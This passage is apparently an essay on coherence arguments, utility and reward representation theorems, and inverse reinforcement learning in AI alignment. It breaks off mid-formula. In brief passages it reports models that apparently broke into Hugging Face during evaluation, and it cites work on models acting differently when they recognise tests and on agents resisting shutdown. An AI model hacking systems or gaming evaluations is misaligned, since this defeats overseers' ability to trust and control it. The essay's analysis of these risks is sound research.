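Philosophers knew about this problem long before it came up in AI. John Broome's example is Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than climb in the Alps, would rather stay home than visit Rome, and would rather climb than stay home. These preferences look cyclic until Maurice explains that staying home is cowardly when he could have gone climbing, but fine when the alternative was sightseeing. Staying home is therefore two different options, and Maurice ranks the fine one first, then Rome, then the Alps, then the cowardly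 one.

In *Rational Preference* (1996), James Dreier pointed out that if we may always split options as finely as this defense does, nobody's choices can reveal intransitive preferences. If someone chooses X over Y, later Y over Z, and later still Z over X, the choices happen at different times, so the Y in the first need not be the same option as the Y in the second. Dreier concluded that this splitting, which philosophers call fine individuation, threatens to trivialize the axioms. Shah later found the paper and wrote that it contains basically all the technical content of the 2018 essay.

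Dreier would ask people whether they were drawing such distinctions when they chose. If Maurice never thought about cowardice, the excuse fails. Broome would instead treat two outcomes as different only if the difference could justify a preference between them. Both remedies use information beyond the choices, either about the chooser's thoughts or about what it is reasonable to care about. Broome's standard is especially hard to apply to an AI, since part of the worry is that the AI might care about things no reasonable person would.

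In a comment on the essay, Shah explains that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem makes a description of choices shorter. With ten possible outcomes there are 45 pairs to choose between, but if the choices are transitive, a ranked list of ten items covers all of them. Nobody could list the choices between the infinitely many gambles over those outcomes, but if the agent satisfies the axioms, ten utilities are enough to work them all out. Most of this saving disappears when the outcomes are histories instead of, say, ten kinds of fruit. An agent with two options at each of 20 steps has 1,048,576 possible histories, and the utility function can assign any number to each of them. Writing down the function that fits the twitching robot requires copying out the robot's behavior.

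In the same comment, Shah also imagines a world without chance, in which an AI can predict exactly what will happen. A sound argument that AI is dangerous should work there too, since perfect foresight would hardly make an AI safer. But the axioms about gambles have no use in such a world, and the theorem reduces to the claim that an AI that chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. That claim alone doesn't imply a catastrophe, so any argument that seems to derive one from the full theorem must rely on some other assumption.

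### From fitting an agent to being true of it

Philosophers have long argued about the step from "this utility function fits the agent" to "the agent has these desires", though mostly in connection with beliefs. Savage's theorem derives probabilities as well as utilities from a person's preferences. Lyle Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000), showed that a different set of beliefs fits the same preferences equally well, so the theorem alone doesn't establish that those probabilities are the person's degrees of belief.

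Suppose the theorem gives a person a probability p for each state of the world and a utility u for each result. Zynda defines another measure of belief:

b = 9p + 1

The value of b runs from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain, and it breaks the rules of probability. If rain has a probability of 0.3 and sun 0.7, b is 3.7 for rain and 7.3 for sun. These add up to 11, but b for "rain or sun" is 10. Zynda then changes the rule for choosing, so that the person maximizes the sum of (b × u) − u over the possible states instead of the sum of p × u.

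Say the chance of sun is 70%, a picnic is worth 10 in the sun and 0 in the rain, and a museum is worth 6 either way. The ordinary rule gives the picnic 7 and the museum 6. Zynda's rule gives the picnic 73 − 10 = 63 and the museum 66 − 12 = 54. Totals under Zynda's rule are always nine times the ordinary ones, so both rules rank the options the same way. A person's preferences therefore can't show that they have ordinary probabilities and follow the ordinary rule, rather than having Zynda's alternative beliefs and following his rule.

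The trick doesn't depend on b being just p in other units, as Fahrenheit is Celsius in other units. If we square the probabilities and change the rule to take square roots before averaging, the choices again stay the same. There may be good reasons to favor the ordinary description, such as simplicity, but they don't follow from the theorem.

Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg extended the criticism in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011). People have used these theorems to define degrees of belief and utilities, and to argue that everyone ought to have probabilistic beliefs and maximize expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorems support neither use. Real people's preferences violate the axioms, so a definition based on the theorems would leave them without any beliefs or desires. Stipulating that "degree of belief" means whatever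 number the representation contains would establish nothing about degrees of belief in the ordinary sense.

Other philosophers reply that having beliefs and desires just is fitting such a description. Patrick Maher, in *Betting on Theories* (1993), treats probabilities and utilities as a device for interpreting a person's preferences. On his view, the right ones are those that make the best sense of the preferences, and they need not match any further fact in the person's head. This is a respectable position about people, and it rules out Zynda's b, because b makes ordinary behavior look bizarre.

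But it doesn't help the argument about AI. If having a utility function just means behaving in a way that fits one, the twitching robot has one too, so having one is no cause for alarm. Someone who holds Maher's view can reply that the best interpretation of the robot is that it wants nothing. That seems right, but it depends on a standard of good interpretation that isn't part of the theorem. Shah similarly points out that if we define an AI's preferences by what it would choose given plenty of time to think, thermostats and rocks have preferences too unless we define "choose" carefully.

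### Where the emptiness ends

The construction depends on assigning utility to whole histories. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell prove that some policies can no longer be rationalized as utility maximization when only the final state of a history has value. Their proof assumes that the current state and the agent's action determine the next state.

Suppose there are three rooms, A, B and C. The agent can get from any room to any other in one step, and its policy is to stay where it is. For staying in A to be optimal, A must be worth at least as much as B and C, because the agent could have gone to either. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so all three rooms must have the same value. But then every policy is optimal.

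An observer who only watches the agent stay in A would miss this, since an agent that likes A best would do the same. The observer would also have to put the agent in B and see that it stays there. Applying the theorem therefore requires knowing the agent's policy, and a recording of one run is not enough because the policy also covers situations that never arise in that run.

It also rules out fairly little. On the last step, a policy assigns a destination to each of the three rooms, which makes 27 possible policies. Six of them send the agent to a different destination from each room, and these are ruled out because they are optimal only if all the rooms have equal value. Staying put is one of the six, and going from A to B to C to A is another. The remaining 21 fit values that favor some rooms over others. With ten rooms, only about one policy in 2,750 is ruled out. And since every room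 is always within reach, nothing the agent does before the last step affects where it can end up. It could twitch until the last step, then walk to its favorite room, and still be optimal. Earlier steps start to matter when the agent can run out of time or fuel, or close a door it cannot reopen.

The distinction between final states and histories also depends on what a state includes. If the rooms contain a camera that records everything, different histories always end in different states, so any behavior again maximizes some utility function over final states. But excluding the past entirely is too restrictive, because a person may care whether they earned their money or stole it, even if their bank balance is the same. Shah notes that utility functions over snapshots of the world cannot capture everything people care about, and that nothing guarantees an AI's utility function would have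 that form.

Another way to restrict the choice is to require simplicity. One commenter called Shah's construction the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals. One plausible connection is that "it wants to win at chess" describes a chess program far more briefly than a list of its moves, while attributing a goal to a random twitch doesn't shorten its description.

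Physical limits also rule out some complex policies. Besides the robot, Shah mentions an agent that has a separate random action for every possible history. With two options per step, a table for histories of 300 steps would need about 10^90 entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could build that agent, although a short program that generates random-looking numbers could imitate it. But limits on size don't exclude the agent that always picks the action starting with "A", whose policy is very simple but still not goal-directed.

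Shah agrees that a certain kind of utility function would be worrying. If a system contains an explicit utility function and calculates how to maximize it, Shah expects the function to be fairly simple and the system to be goal-directed most of the time. The common warning that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to disaster also applies to functions of this kind. If a function instead assigns a 1 or a 0 to each individual history, a small error might be assigning a 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe, which would not be catastrophic. An error about a broad concept, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality, could be far worse, but functions built from such concepts are a small and special class.

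### Pressure on agents that already have preferences

Grace accepts that any behavior could belong to a coherent agent but thinks this matters less than it seems to. Arguments about AI concern what is likely, and a consideration can make some behavior much more likely without ruling anything out. Grace also argues that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits its behavior. Its coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has.

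Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. An outsider could still describe this behavior as coherent, using a utility function that favors this exact sequence. But suppose the program has internal preferences for a membership, for a better membership and for money, and weighs them differently in each comparison. Then it is wasting money by its own standards, so it has a reason to change, and its makers and owner have a reason to change it.

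To show that such inner differences are real, Grace describes two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying sitting in the car. The other couple can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea, and neither person will give in. Both cars are still, but most people would bet on the second one moving first.

Grace thinks that becoming more coherent would probably also make an agent more goal-directed. For example, an agent may be indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. If it becomes coherent, it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start valuing one particular sequence of red and blue purchases. It will then waste less and get more of what it already wanted. An agent that consistently values red balls at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days faces no such internal pressure to change. Its owner may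 still want to change it, if the owner would never pay more than thirteen.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans still violate the axioms in well-known ways, after hundreds of thousands of years in which the pressure could have acted on them. And the argument doesn't obviously apply to a system that starts with nothing like preferences.

In the comments, Grace and Shah found that this last concession settled much of their disagreement. Both accept that an agent that weakly has goals may come under pressure to have them more strongly. Shah had questioned the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals. Shah thought that step probably held for the systems people would build, but doubted that pure reasoning could establish it. An expert system, which applies rules that people have written down, might in principle become superhuman without caring about anything.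 Grace suggested that systems with no goals at all probably face no such pressure, and that nobody knows how strong it is for other systems.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to Grace that before asking how likely AI systems are to become expected utility maximizers, we need to say what it means for a real system to be one. If the definition is based on behavior, everything qualifies. Grace appeals instead to what is inside the agent, but in a footnote tentatively defines a preference as something in the agent that tends to produce actions favoring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo objected that this is still a definition based on behavior.

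Ngo compared utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but this doesn't show that a person has a number of health points. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that a theorem showing that doctors should sort emergency patients by something like health points would be a great advance, even if it left the meaning of "damage" open. Ngo agreed that the number could help sort patients, but expected trouble if someone tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible. Someone designing or inspecting an AI is more like the liver's designer, since they need to know what the parts do.

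Ngo's objection doesn't refute the example of the two cars, where we know what the inner parts are and what they want. For neural networks, researchers would have to find the corresponding parts, or at least show that a system pursues the same outcomes when its circumstances change. Until then, the pressure Grace describes is a reasonable hypothesis, but we don't know how many systems it applies to.

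### The premise that outcomes matter

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, accepts the central argument of Shah's essay in a review but doubts that Yudkowsky made the mistake it corrects. Kosoy reads Yudkowsky as claiming only that if an agent is goal-directed, expected utility maximization is the right mathematical model of it. Kosoy adds that this claim is not worth much without further constraints on the utility function, and concludes that the theorem's setting is too limited for studying goals and that mathematicians should look for a better one.

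Shah had hoped that useful AI systems without goals might be possible because the theorem is empty, and Kosoy disagreed more sharply with this. Protecting the world from dangerous AI may require long-term planning, which Kosoy regards as goal-directed almost by definition. Shah offered Google Maps as a system that plans well and does not try to acquire resources. Kosoy answered that Google Maps uses a model of the world that people gave it, while a generally intelligent system would have to build its own, and any sufficiently sophisticated model would include the fact that resources are useful. That is plausible, but a system could know that resources are useful for some end without having that end. In the same discussion, Shah reported being more inclined than before to expect goal-directed systems, for a reason unrelated to the theorems. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by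 rewarding what it does, had come to look like a more promising route to powerful AI.

Yudkowsky replied to Shah's essay in the second half of 2026 with an argument centered on training. If an AI has cyclic preferences over fruit and trades in circles, one could in theory explain this by supposing that it values histories containing circular trades. But almost any reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes will give low scores to circular strategies, and so will remove the cyclic preferences. Yudkowsky therefore thought that Shah had lost track of the original argument.

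Yudkowsky gave the example of an incident at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026), OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026 that, while it was evaluating two of its models, they had broken into the platform on their own. A system with random preferences over histories could hardly have done this, because breaking into a company's computers takes many steps that are useful only for what they make possible later. The incident is good evidence that training now produces systems that can steer toward an outcome during a task, but much weaker evidence that they care only about outcomes.

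A commenter in the same thread divided Yudkowsky's argument into two parts: that outcomes are what matter to the agent, and that if so, a highly competent agent will seek resources and resist interference. Shah's point was that the second part depends on the first, because an agent could competently satisfy a desire to act at random and never plan ahead. The commenter agreed that training on outcomes is a perfectly good reason to believe the first part, and even called it a strong default expectation that powerful AI systems will care almost exclusively about outcomes. But this is a prediction about what developers will do and what their methods will produce, and it doesn't follow from any coherence theorem.

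Someone in the thread objected that "coherence arguments" is the best name available for a wide class of arguments, including Yudkowsky's. The reply was that people have always used the term for the part about agents that steer effectively toward outcomes, not for the prediction about training. The label matters little as long as nobody presents the prediction as mathematics. One participant illustrated the difference with a classroom of teenagers who trade pretend stocks. They don't care how much pretend money they end up with, only that the prices show funny numbers such as 69 and 666, so they pass up easy profits all day. Another participant replied that these students will soon run out of money, and that whoever trades sensibly will then set the prices. Both are right, because the students are making no mistakes by their own standards but will still lose influence if the game runs long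 enough and someone else in the room wants the money.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, names three arguments for expecting ruthless AI systems that care only about consequences: external competition, internal competition and training. In external competition, agents that care about outcomes outcompete those that don't, as in the classroom. In internal competition, a single agent's desires about the future may win out over its other desires because they give the agent a reason to plan against the others. One of Shah's commenters had similarly suggested that a goal-directed part of an AI would tend to purge the rest. Shah answered that proving this would require assumptions about what the rest of the AI is like.

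The training argument is the most direct of the three, but it also has a gap. Training removes a preference only if acting on it lowers the agent's score. An agent that trades in circles when each swap costs a penny will lose the habit, but one that does so only when swaps are free will score as well as any other and may keep it. Similarly, training pushes against a reluctance to lie or to break into other people's computers if those acts would have raised the score, and strengthens it if the graders penalize them. The extent to which a system ends up caring only about outcomes therefore depends on what its developers reward and on which of the equally successful policies training happens to find.

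Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, observes that language models generally seem nice, especially those from before developers turned to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Byrnes finds it implausible that this niceness is just a front for scheming. Those earlier models learned mostly by imitating human writing, so their training put less pressure on them to care about outcomes. Their good behavior is therefore poor evidence about systems trained for long periods on results alone.

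## Reward functions that fit any policy, and goals that no reward function fits

Every policy is optimal for infinitely many reward functions, even though reward functions look much more restrictive than utility functions over whole histories. A utility function over histories can fit any behavior because it can assign a separate number to every history. A reward function usually depends only on the current state and action, and later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones. With two states and two actions, it consists of only four numbers, however long the agent runs.

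### Working backward from behavior

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm is given a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning is the reverse problem of finding a reward function that explains a given policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the problem as a way to teach machines skills by having them watch experts, and to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimizing.

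A reward function would be more useful than a record of the behavior, because goals carry over to new situations. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a rat that sometimes wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and at other times wants the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging its two routes might send it straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. Combining the two goals gives a route that collects all three.

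Suppose Nora drinks coffee at breakfast and tea at dinner. The meals are the states and the drinks are the actions. Ng and Russell's theorem implies that a policy is optimal exactly when the agent could not earn more, from any state, by changing one action and then going back to the policy. The meals alternate whatever Nora drinks, so her policy is optimal exactly when coffee earns at least as much as tea at breakfast and tea earns at least as much as coffee at dinner. Rewards of 3 for coffee and 1 for tea meet the breakfast condition, and so do 300 and 1. Zero for everything meets both conditions, because every policy then earns the same.

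Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. To choose among the rewards that fit, they suggest looking for the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, that means assigning 1 to Nora's coffee at breakfast and −1 to her tea. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but the wide margin comes from the selection rule, and Nora may barely care what she drinks.

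### Behavior as a planner applied to a reward

So far we have assumed that Nora gets what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the reward function into a policy π, including all the person's biases and mistakes:

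p(R) = π

Perhaps Nora prefers tea at both meals but is half asleep at breakfast and takes whatever is in the pot. Then R rewards tea at both meals, and p works well in the evening and badly in the morning.

An observer sees only the policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. Nora's behavior is therefore compatible with her loving tea, hating it, or not caring about it.

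They then describe three pairs of planner and reward that fit any policy at all. Applied to Nora, the pairs assign these rewards:

| Planner | Coffee at breakfast | Tea at breakfast | Coffee at dinner | Tea at dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: ignores the rewards and always produces Nora's policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
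| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Each pair produces coffee at breakfast and tea at dinner. Nora is perfectly rational under the greedy planner, but under the anti-greedy planner she makes the worst possible choice at every meal. An assistant who accepted the greedy pair would bring her coffee at breakfast, while one who accepted the anti-greedy pair would bring her tea.

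Watching Nora for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. They also cite a proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that whatever an assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. If the assistant brings one drink and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss is 2. An assistant that always brings coffee could lose 2, and one that tosses a coin to choose the drink could still lose 1 on average.

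### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't eliminate the anti-greedy pair, even though the pair seems contrived. They use a standard measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the object.

Suppose the shortest program for Nora's true planner and reward is 10,000 bits long. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward takes perhaps 100 bits and gives a program for her policy. Another 100 bits are enough to turn her policy into the greedy pair, whose reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. The greedy pair therefore needs at most 10,200 bits. The same reasoning applies if we start from the simplest pair, so the degenerate pairs are always close to the minimum length.

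Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A realistic planner has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A policy records what people paid, but not how much of it was a mistake. People from different cultures disagree about such judgments, and one person may change their mind after hearing an argument.

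Even if this conjecture is wrong, reversed rewards are still a problem. We can take any pair that fits, multiply the reward by −1, and have the planner undo the change before it plans. The new pair gives the same policy and needs only a few more bits. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who wants something from a person who wants the opposite and plans against their own wants.

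The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for Nora's true planner and reward, and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the argument to languages in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner or reversing a reward, have short programs. Ordinary languages meet this condition, since a greedy planner is little more than a loop over the available actions. But there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. This is a gap in the proof, though someone could exploit it only by building the answer into the language.

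Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If a measure counts a program's running time as well as its length, some degenerate pairs are still simple by that measure. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs in the table, but a combination of them could still meet the requirement, such as one whose planner is indifferent at breakfast and greedy at dinner.

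Armstrong and Mindermann say we also need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. For Nora, one such assumption might be that people make more mistakes when they are half asleep, so her tea at dinner is better evidence of her tastes than her coffee at breakfast. No amount of observation could establish that assumption, because every observation also fits a planner that is perverse at dinner. But people often agree about what other people want and where they go wrong, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

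Looking inside the agent might also help. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet neither explanation requires an absurd planner. If Alice were a program, we could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad. That works only if the program's variables are accurately named.

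### What stronger assumptions recover

If we assume that an agent behaves optimally, experiments can reveal a lot about its reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Differences in zero point and unit never affect what an optimal agent does, as with von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. Other differences have no effect on behavior in one environment but change it in another.

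For example, an agent in a maze might always take a shortest path to square x. It may like only x, or it may also like square y a little and pass through y whenever that doesn't make the trip longer. An experimenter can tell which by moving the walls. Suppose the agent then settles for y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 20%, y must be worth at least 21% as much to the agent as x.

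An experimenter who can build any environment needs only a few to estimate an agent's rewards. If there are 100 states, each experiment can have the agent choose between the states in many pairs, which eliminates half the candidates for its favorite. Seven experiments are enough to find the favorite, and seven more to find the state it likes least. The experimenter then values the other states using gambles between these two, as the von Neumann-Morgenstern proof does with the banana. Seven experiments of this kind, each covering all the states at once, determine every reward to within 1% of the range. The total is about 21 experiments, and Amin and Singh prove that the number grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

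No experiment can rule out that an agent has zero reward everywhere, because such an agent may do anything, including exactly what some other agent would do. And if the agent were anti-greedy, the same procedure would return the exact opposite of its reward function, with no sign of error.

A common way to allow for mistakes is to assume that the agent chooses better actions more often, with a specific formula for how much more often. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities then equals the difference between their values. Researchers apply the same idea to the probabilities of language models. If Nora has coffee on 73% of mornings and tea on the rest, coffee is worth log(73/27), or about 1, more than tea at breakfast. We can calculate this difference only because she sometimes makes the mistake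 of choosing tea. If she always had coffee, we would learn only that she preferred it. The data determine only the difference between the values, so they could be 1 and 0 or 101 and 100.

The value of an action includes the rewards it leads to later, which creates a further ambiguity. Suppose a man can either stay at home or walk to a shop and then go straight home. One reward function gives him -1 for setting out and 10 at the shop. Another gives him 8 for setting out and nothing at the shop. If a step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%, the 10 is worth 9 when he leaves home, so setting out is worth 8 under both functions. If someone reroutes the road to an empty field, he would stay at home under the first function but set out under the second. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a family of such reward functions, all of which produce the same behavior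 in the original environment.

We could settle the question by watching him on both roads. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that for agents who err in this way, observing behavior in two suitably different environments is typically enough to determine the reward. Observing two agents with the same rewards but different amounts of patience can also be enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland and colleagues, 2022) gives an easy way to check exactly when several experts determine the reward up to a constant. It also shows that some data sets that leave the reward undetermined are still good enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment. Predicting what an agent will do may therefore require less information than identifying its actual reward function.

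These results still depend on the assumed model of the agent, and a perfect fit doesn't confirm the model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* describes a 2024 experiment with two experts whose patience the observer didn't know. For every combination of patience levels the researchers tried, some reward function reproduced both experts' behavior exactly. About 40% of these reward functions did badly on new tasks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the same warning about wrong assumptions in general, but adds that some predictions about changed conditions still hold when the assumptions are wrong.

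AI systems may also violate the assumption that an agent behaves the same way whether or not someone is collecting data. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when a model can recognize an evaluation and act differently in it, its behavior in a limited number of tests may not identify its objective. Adding test environments helps only if the model behaves in them as it would elsewhere.

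### One policy or a ranking of all of them

In inverse reinforcement learning, too many reward functions fit the same behavior. Other researchers have asked whether there are goals that no reward function fits. The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004, is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected total of a numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if this is true, and if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as the AI pioneer John McCarthy held, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

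If a goal is just a single policy, the hypothesis is almost trivially true. If the policy is deterministic, the greedy pair's reward function makes it optimal and strictly better than any policy that acts differently in a state the agent reaches. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that no such reward function makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because if mixing the three is optimal, always playing rock is too.

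But a goal usually involves more than a favorite policy. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, 2021) consider a robot that should reach a certain square. "Get there as fast as possible" doesn't determine whether standing still is better than walking into a fire. They therefore ask whether reward functions can also express a set of acceptable policies, or a ranking of policies from best to worst.

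Nora chooses coffee or tea at breakfast and again at dinner, so she has four possible policies. She could rank them in 24 ways without ties, but only 8 of those rankings fit a reward function. A policy's total reward is the sum of what it earns at each meal, so the worst policy must make the opposite choice from the best one at both meals. For example, if coffee followed by tea earns the most, tea followed by coffee must earn the least. A reward function can still rank any of the four policies first.

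Observing that an AI's behavior maximizes some reward reveals almost nothing about the AI, since some reward function fits any single policy. Fitting a ranking is more demanding, so a developer who says that a reward function captures everything they want from an AI has made a strong claim, which may be false.

Abel and colleagues prove this with an example that has the same structure as Nora's meals. Suppose her doctor wants her to have exactly one coffee a day, at either breakfast or dinner. Coffee then tea and tea then coffee are both acceptable, but two coffees or two teas are not. The daily rewards of the two acceptable policies add up to a sum that contains each of four rewards once: coffee at breakfast, tea at breakfast, coffee at dinner and tea at dinner. The two unacceptable policies have the same sum, so the acceptable ones can't both beat the unacceptable ones. If the two acceptable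 policies tie for best, all four must tie. Discounting changes how much dinner counts but doesn't affect the argument.

Skalse and Abate describe exactly which sets of policies a reward function can make optimal. Each state must have a list of permitted actions, and the optimal policies must be all the policies that use only those actions. No reward function fits the doctor's rule, because each drink is fine at each meal and only the combination matters. For the same reason, no reward function fits "always move in the same direction" for a robot on a grid.

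Such goals aren't rare. For each of many settings, Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward function fit each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward function that fit, and sets with less similar policies were less likely to have one. The check is quick because a policy's value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so the task reduces to a list of linear inequalities. A standard algorithm either solves them or shows that they have no solution.

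A goal may also have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single reward function that works in all of them. Suppose Nora's first choice is coffee at both breakfast and dinner, her last choice is tea at both, and she ranks the two mixed policies equally in between. Ignoring discounting, if breakfast and dinner are equally frequent, the reward for coffee must exceed the reward for tea by the same amount at both meals. In a household with two dinners for every breakfast, the difference must be twice as large at breakfast as at dinner, so no single reward function suits both households.

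### Five conditions for a reward function

The doctor's rule does have a reward function if the state records what Nora drank at breakfast. "Dinner after coffee" and "dinner after tea" are then different states, so tea can earn 1 in one and coffee can earn 1 in the other. If the state records the whole history, the hypothesis becomes easy to satisfy again. Bowling and colleagues show that if preferences over gambles between histories satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, one can reward each step by how much it raises the utility of the history so far. But computing that reward may require remembering the entire history.

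A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth axiom, called temporal γ-indifference. When the same experience comes before two different futures, the axiom requires the strength of the agent's preference between them to be multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends on the experience but not on the futures. If a trip to Rome is worth 10 more than a trip to Oslo and the factor for a day of waiting is 0.9, then waiting a day and going to Rome must be worth 9 more than waiting a day and going to Oslo. An earlier experience may therefore weaken or erase a preference, but it may not reverse it. The doctor's rule violates this axiom because coffee at breakfast makes tea better at dinner, and tea at breakfast makes coffee better.

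Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a reward and a discount for each step represent them. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem. The reward is unique except for its unit, so this representation is much more informative than the pairs that fit Nora's behavior. It is also far more compact. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that a closely related condition, that the past should not affect how an agent compares possible futures, reduces the description from one number per history to two per step. For 20 of Nora's meals, starting with breakfast, the description needs eight numbers instead of 1,048,576.

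People often violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms in experiments. Bowling and colleagues reply that their theorem concerns goals, not how well people pursue them. That is a fair defense, but it relies on the distinction between planner and reward, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed we can't draw from behavior alone.

### Goals that break the conditions

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list the reward hypothesis as one of three assumptions that their field takes too much for granted. (The other two are that researchers should focus on environments rather than agents, and that learning ends when the agent finds a solution.) A goal expressed as a reward function must satisfy all five axioms, and they want developers to ask whether it should. Completeness, for example, rules out the preferences of a person who can't compare happiness with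 justice, or a walk on the beach with breakfast. It also rules out the preferential gaps that Thornley proposes for agents that don't resist shutdown, although developers might still be able to use rewards to train such an agent. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan recommend knowing the hypothesis's limits and considering other ways to describe goals, but they don't reject it.

Limits on averages can violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while keeping the average delay to 10 minutes or less. Route X earns $10 with a 20-minute delay, and route Y earns $4 with a 10-minute delay. The company prefers Y, because X breaks the limit. Now suppose that half the trips are canceled, earning nothing and causing no delay. X then averages $5 and 10 minutes, while Y averages $2 and 5 minutes. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers X. This reversal violates independence,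 because the same chance of cancellation was added to both routes. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that such objectives don't always count as goals under their definition, but the example might instead show that the definition is too narrow.

Strict priorities, such as the one Benavoli and colleagues give to shutdown instructions, violate continuity. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) prove that an agent that prioritizes avoiding some outcome above everything else needs two numbers instead of one. The agent first compares the chances of staying safe, and uses the ordinary reward only to break ties. In their illustration, the agent gives up a large reward when a safer path is available, but pursues the reward when both paths are equally safe.

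No single penalty for disaster, however large, guarantees that an agent will put safety first in every environment. If a disaster subtracts 1 million points, an extra one-in-a-million risk lowers the agent's expected score by 1 point, and the agent will accept that risk for a reward of 2. Raising the penalty to 10 million only means that the reward must exceed 10 points. In any single environment with finitely many policies, some penalty is large enough to give safety strict priority, but a penalty that works in a developer's tests can fail once the agent encounters larger rewards or smaller risks.

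## The reward function implied by every language model

A language model is also a policy. The prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the model gives each possible answer a probability. Developers often train language models to maximize a reward, with a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the version they started from. If training finds the best policy for this objective, a short formula recovers the reward from the two models' probabilities. But the formula also returns a reward for any other pair of models, including pairs that weren't trained this way.

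### From a reward to a model and back

For a given prompt, let r(y) be the reward for answer y, π(y) the model's probability of giving that answer, and q(y) the reference model's probability. Training tries to maximize the average, over the model's answers, of

r(y) − β ln(π(y) / q(y))

where the positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the answer with the highest reward. With it, the best policy is

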